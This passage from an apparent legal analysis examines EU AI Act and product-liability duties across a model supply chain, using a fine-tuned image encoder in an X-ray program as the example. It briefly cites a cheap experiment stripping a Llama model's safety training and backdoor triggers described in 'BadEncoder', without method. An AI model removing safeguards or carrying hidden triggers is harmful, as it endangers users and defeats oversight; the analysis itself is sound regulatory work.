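A third of the original compute is about 4.1 × 10²², nearly 6,700 times as much. To reach that with full fine-tuning on pictures of the same size, the firm would have to train on more than 13 billion pictures, a third as many as the supplier used.

Suppliers don't always disclose how much compute they used to train a model. If the firm can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold becomes 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for one with systemic risk. The firm's own compute is far below both thresholds.

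Small safety edits also fall well below the threshold of a third of the original model's training compute. Hardening CLIP with FARE took about 0.2 per cent of CLIP's training compute, and the Safety Direction Adapter for language models involves no training. A builder who makes such an edit is therefore very unlikely to become the provider of a general-purpose model. If the original supplier makes the edit, the Commission regards the result as the same model, and the supplier has to keep the model's documentation up to date.

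The weakness of this test is that compute is a poor measure of how much a change affects safety. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200. A firm that did this would be as far below the threshold as one that added a safeguard. Because compute is only an indicator, the Commission could still argue that removing a model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the threshold and says it may change its approach.

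A firm that crossed the threshold would normally have to document only its own changes and new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the firm would also have to notify the Commission, then assess and reduce the risks of its version.

### What component suppliers owe the device maker

The X-ray program is a finished AI system, and probably a high-risk one. The AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment, or when it is a safety component of such a product. The device maker developed the program and sells it, so the maker is the provider and has to show that the whole system meets the Act's requirements.

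Another company can take over that role. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, this happens when a company

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market,
- substantially modifies such a system, or
- changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

A hospital that retrained the X-ray program on its own patients' data might become the provider through substantial modification. A company that adapted a general picture assistant for diagnosis could become the provider by changing the assistant's purpose. Neither rule has a compute threshold. The fine-tuning firm probably doesn't become a provider in any of these ways, because it changed the model before anyone had built it into a system.

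When a new company becomes the provider, the first provider has to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The first provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

A company that supplies a model or other component for a high-risk system has a separate duty to make a written agreement with the system's provider. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July amendments, added breaches of both duties to the list of offences that carry fines.

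Free and open-source components are exempt from the written agreement unless they are general-purpose models. Open-source general-purpose models are instead exempt from the documentation duty in Article 53. The supplier's duties therefore depend on both the type of model and the licence.

| Type of encoder | Licence | Article 53 documentation | Article 25 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Commercial | Yes | Yes |
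| General-purpose model | Free and open-source | Only with systemic risk | Yes |
| Other model | Commercial | No | Yes |
| Other model | Free and open-source | No | Probably not |

The Article 53 exemption requires public weights, no charge, and permission for anyone to use, change and redistribute the model. A licence doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. A qualifying licence may include proportionate safety restrictions.

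If the encoder in the example has an open-source licence, it probably belongs in the last row. The encoder's supplier then has no duty under either article to tell anyone about the gore edit. The fine-tuning firm sells its model, so it needs an agreement with the device maker, but it can pass on only what it knows.

Article 25 is also not in force yet. The 2026 amendments postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. If a company lawfully sells the first copy of its X-ray program before the 2028 date, it can keep selling the same type and does not have to meet the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

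### Robots and image generators

The amendments took most machinery out of the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems. A robot arm that counts as machinery will instead be covered by AI requirements that the Commission must add to the EU's Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028. Article 25 is not on the EU's list of the parts of the AI Act that the new requirements must reflect. A company that supplies a robot foundation model might therefore have no equivalent duty to help the robot's maker, unless the Commission chooses to add one.

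A stricter rule for image generators took effect on 2 December 2026. Companies may not market a system whose purpose is to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. They also may not market a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates such material if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The rule doesn't prescribe where in the pipeline the safeguards go. Its explanatory text mentions data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails and output filters. The safeguards must account for foreseeable workarounds that need no significant technical modification, so a filter that users can turn off with one setting would probably not be enough by itself. It is less clear whether a company must also guard against fine-tuning. The duty rests on whoever markets the image generator, so a company that publishes only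 a text encoder doesn't have it.

### Who compensates the patient

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. It covers software, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. It does not specifically mention model weights, but its definition of a component includes any intangible item that a manufacturer builds into a product. A supplier's argument that a file of weights is mere information, and therefore not a product, seems weak once the file is running inside a medical program.

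The device maker is liable for defects in its program, including those caused by a component it built in. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective. Suppose the patient's losses are €300,000 and all three companies are liable. The patient can claim the full amount from any of them, and the company that pays can try to recover a share from the others. A contract between the companies can't reduce what the patient receives.

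The patient has to prove that the program was defective and that the defect caused the injury. This would be hard without access to the weights, so a court can order the companies to disclose evidence. The court presumes a defect if a company refuses, or if the program broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The companies can still challenge these presumptions.

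A patient could claim against the device maker much more easily than against the encoder's supplier. People are entitled to expect a program sold to detect collapsed lungs to detect them reasonably well. It is less clear what they can expect of a general image encoder, because that depends partly on which uses were reasonably foreseeable. The patient would have a stronger case against the supplier if it had advertised the encoder for medical images.

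The fine-tuning firm is in a worse position than under the AI Act. It produced its own component, so it is liable if that component is defective. It might also count as the manufacturer if it substantially modified the supplier's product. Unless product safety rules set another standard, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the first manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the hazard or increases the risk. Turning a general encoder into one for diagnosis could easily meet both conditions, even though the firm used only 0.005 per cent of the original training compute. The Commission's guidelines expressly do not apply to liability law, so the firm cannot avoid liability by being below their one-third threshold.

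Many of the harms discussed in earlier sections fall outside the directive. It covers death, physical injury (such as a wrist broken by a robot arm), medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that is not used for work. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses don't count by themselves, so a recruitment classifier that overlooks female surgeons normally can't lead to a claim under the directive.

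People harmed in those other ways depend on other laws. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive and later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back.

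### Defences for the supplier and the fine-tuning firm

The supplier's best defence is probably that the fault lies in the design of the X-ray program. A component maker escapes liability if it proves that the product's defect comes from the product's design or from instructions given by the product's manufacturer. The supplier could argue that nobody should have based a diagnosis on an encoder made for everyday photographs. This argument would be weaker if the supplier knew that medical companies were using the encoder and said nothing about the edit.

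The encoder's supplier could also try to show that the defect probably arose after the release, during fine-tuning. The facts here don't support that, because the gore edit came before fine-tuning. But in a real case, each company might blame the other's training, and an expert would have to compare the encoder's performance on the same X-rays before and after fine-tuning.

This defence is narrower when the supplier keeps control of its software. A supplier that hosts the encoder can't avoid liability by showing that the original release was sound if a later update introduced the fault, or if the supplier failed to provide an update that safety requires. A supplier that publishes its weights can release a corrected version but can't install it on anyone else's computer, so a court may well decide that old copies are outside its control.

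A company can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible while the company controlled the product. What the company itself knew does not matter. This defence would probably fail for faults that researchers have already described, such as the hidden triggers in *BadEncoder*. Some countries may keep or introduce laws that restrict the defence.

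If a court treats the fine-tuning firm as the modifier of somebody else's product, the firm can also escape liability by proving that the defect concerns a part it did not change. This would be easier to argue if the firm had added an adapter or a head and left the supplier's weights unchanged. After full fine-tuning, it would have trouble identifying an unaffected part.

A supplier does not make an old version defective merely by publishing a safer one, so it can offer a hardened encoder alongside the original without admitting that the original was faulty.

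### Free and open-source components

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university research group publishes the encoder without a commercial purpose, the patient cannot claim from the group under the directive. The device maker can still be liable for the defect, because it built the encoder into a commercial product.

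Software that is free to download can still be supplied commercially. The directive's exemption for open-source software doesn't cover software supplied for a price, or in exchange for personal data that the supplier uses for more than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. It is less clear whether a company is acting commercially when it gives away an encoder to attract customers to its paid services, and courts will have to decide. An open-source licence can therefore exempt a supplier from documentation duties under the AI Act but leave it open to a claim under the directive.

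If the fine-tuning firm was a micro or small enterprise when it put its model on the market, the device maker can agree by contract not to recover money from it. The patient can still claim from the firm directly. If the device maker has signed such an agreement and the encoder came from a non-commercial research group, the device maker may have to bear the whole €300,000 when the patient claims from it.

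### When the liability rules start

The new rules cover products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December 2026", which would have left out products first sold on that day. *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December 2026". The 1985 directive still covers earlier products. If the hospital's copy of the X-ray program went on the market in November 2026, the patient would normally have to rely on the 1985 directive, even if the injury happened in 2027.

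Member states also have to write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that, five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not yet put its bill before parliament. A directive generally gives a person no direct claim against a private company until national law provides one. Until Austria passes its law, an Austrian patient would probably have to sue under the existing product liability act, which the courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as the act's wording allows.

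### Who can repair the fault

The company that pays the patient may not be able to repair the encoder. The supplier knows about the gore edit and could train a new version without it. But the device maker uses a copy that the second firm fine-tuned, so the new version would help only after the second firm had fine-tuned it and the device maker had retrained and retested the head. If the second firm has closed down, the device maker needs another firm to do the fine-tuning.

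The device maker can't recover the lost information by changing its model's head, but it can stop selling the program, add a second check or switch to another encoder. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call the limit of what a company can know about the other companies in its supply chain the "accountability horizon". The device maker may know a lot about the fine-tuning firm and almost nothing about the supplier. It can't disclose the supplier's training records to a court if it never had them.

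Test results don't fill this gap. Toh and Jain argue that a safety evaluation of one model does not carry over to its derivatives, because later training can change the tested behaviour. Researchers got uneven results when they moved edited text encoders between image generators, which supports this argument. Toh and Jain add that a developer who publishes weights can no longer monitor, correct or withdraw the copies.

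Once the new rules apply, the device maker will need to have its finished program assessed. Toh and Jain therefore go too far, at least for European high-risk products, when they write that there is no mechanism for evaluating derivatives before people use them. The assessment could catch the fault if the test set contained enough small collapsed lungs, but the device maker wouldn't learn from it that the cause was an edit made two companies earlier. Most products built from public derivatives, whose training is often undocumented, are not high-risk and need no such assessment.

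A device maker can reduce the problem before it buys the component by asking for a list of all safety edits, a copy of the unedited encoder for comparison, and a promise to repair faults within a fixed time. From August 2028, Article 25 will give it a legal basis for requesting information and technical access, but it will still have to negotiate the details. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for such contracts. The liability directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, although a supplier that could have provided a necessary update but did not may lose a defence.

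The law can also restrict how a fault is repaired. Suppose the supplier has collected pictures labelled by race to correct racial bias. Since July 2026, the AI Act has allowed model providers to process such sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. One condition is that no other party gets access to the data. The supplier could therefore use the labels to edit its encoder, but couldn't rely on this permission to give them to builders who wanted to retrain their heads.

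The transition rules may discourage some repairs. If the device maker first sold its program before August 2028, replacing the encoder in 2029 could count as a significant design change and subject the program to all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Leaving a known fault in place would avoid those requirements, but the device maker would still be liable if the fault harmed another patient.
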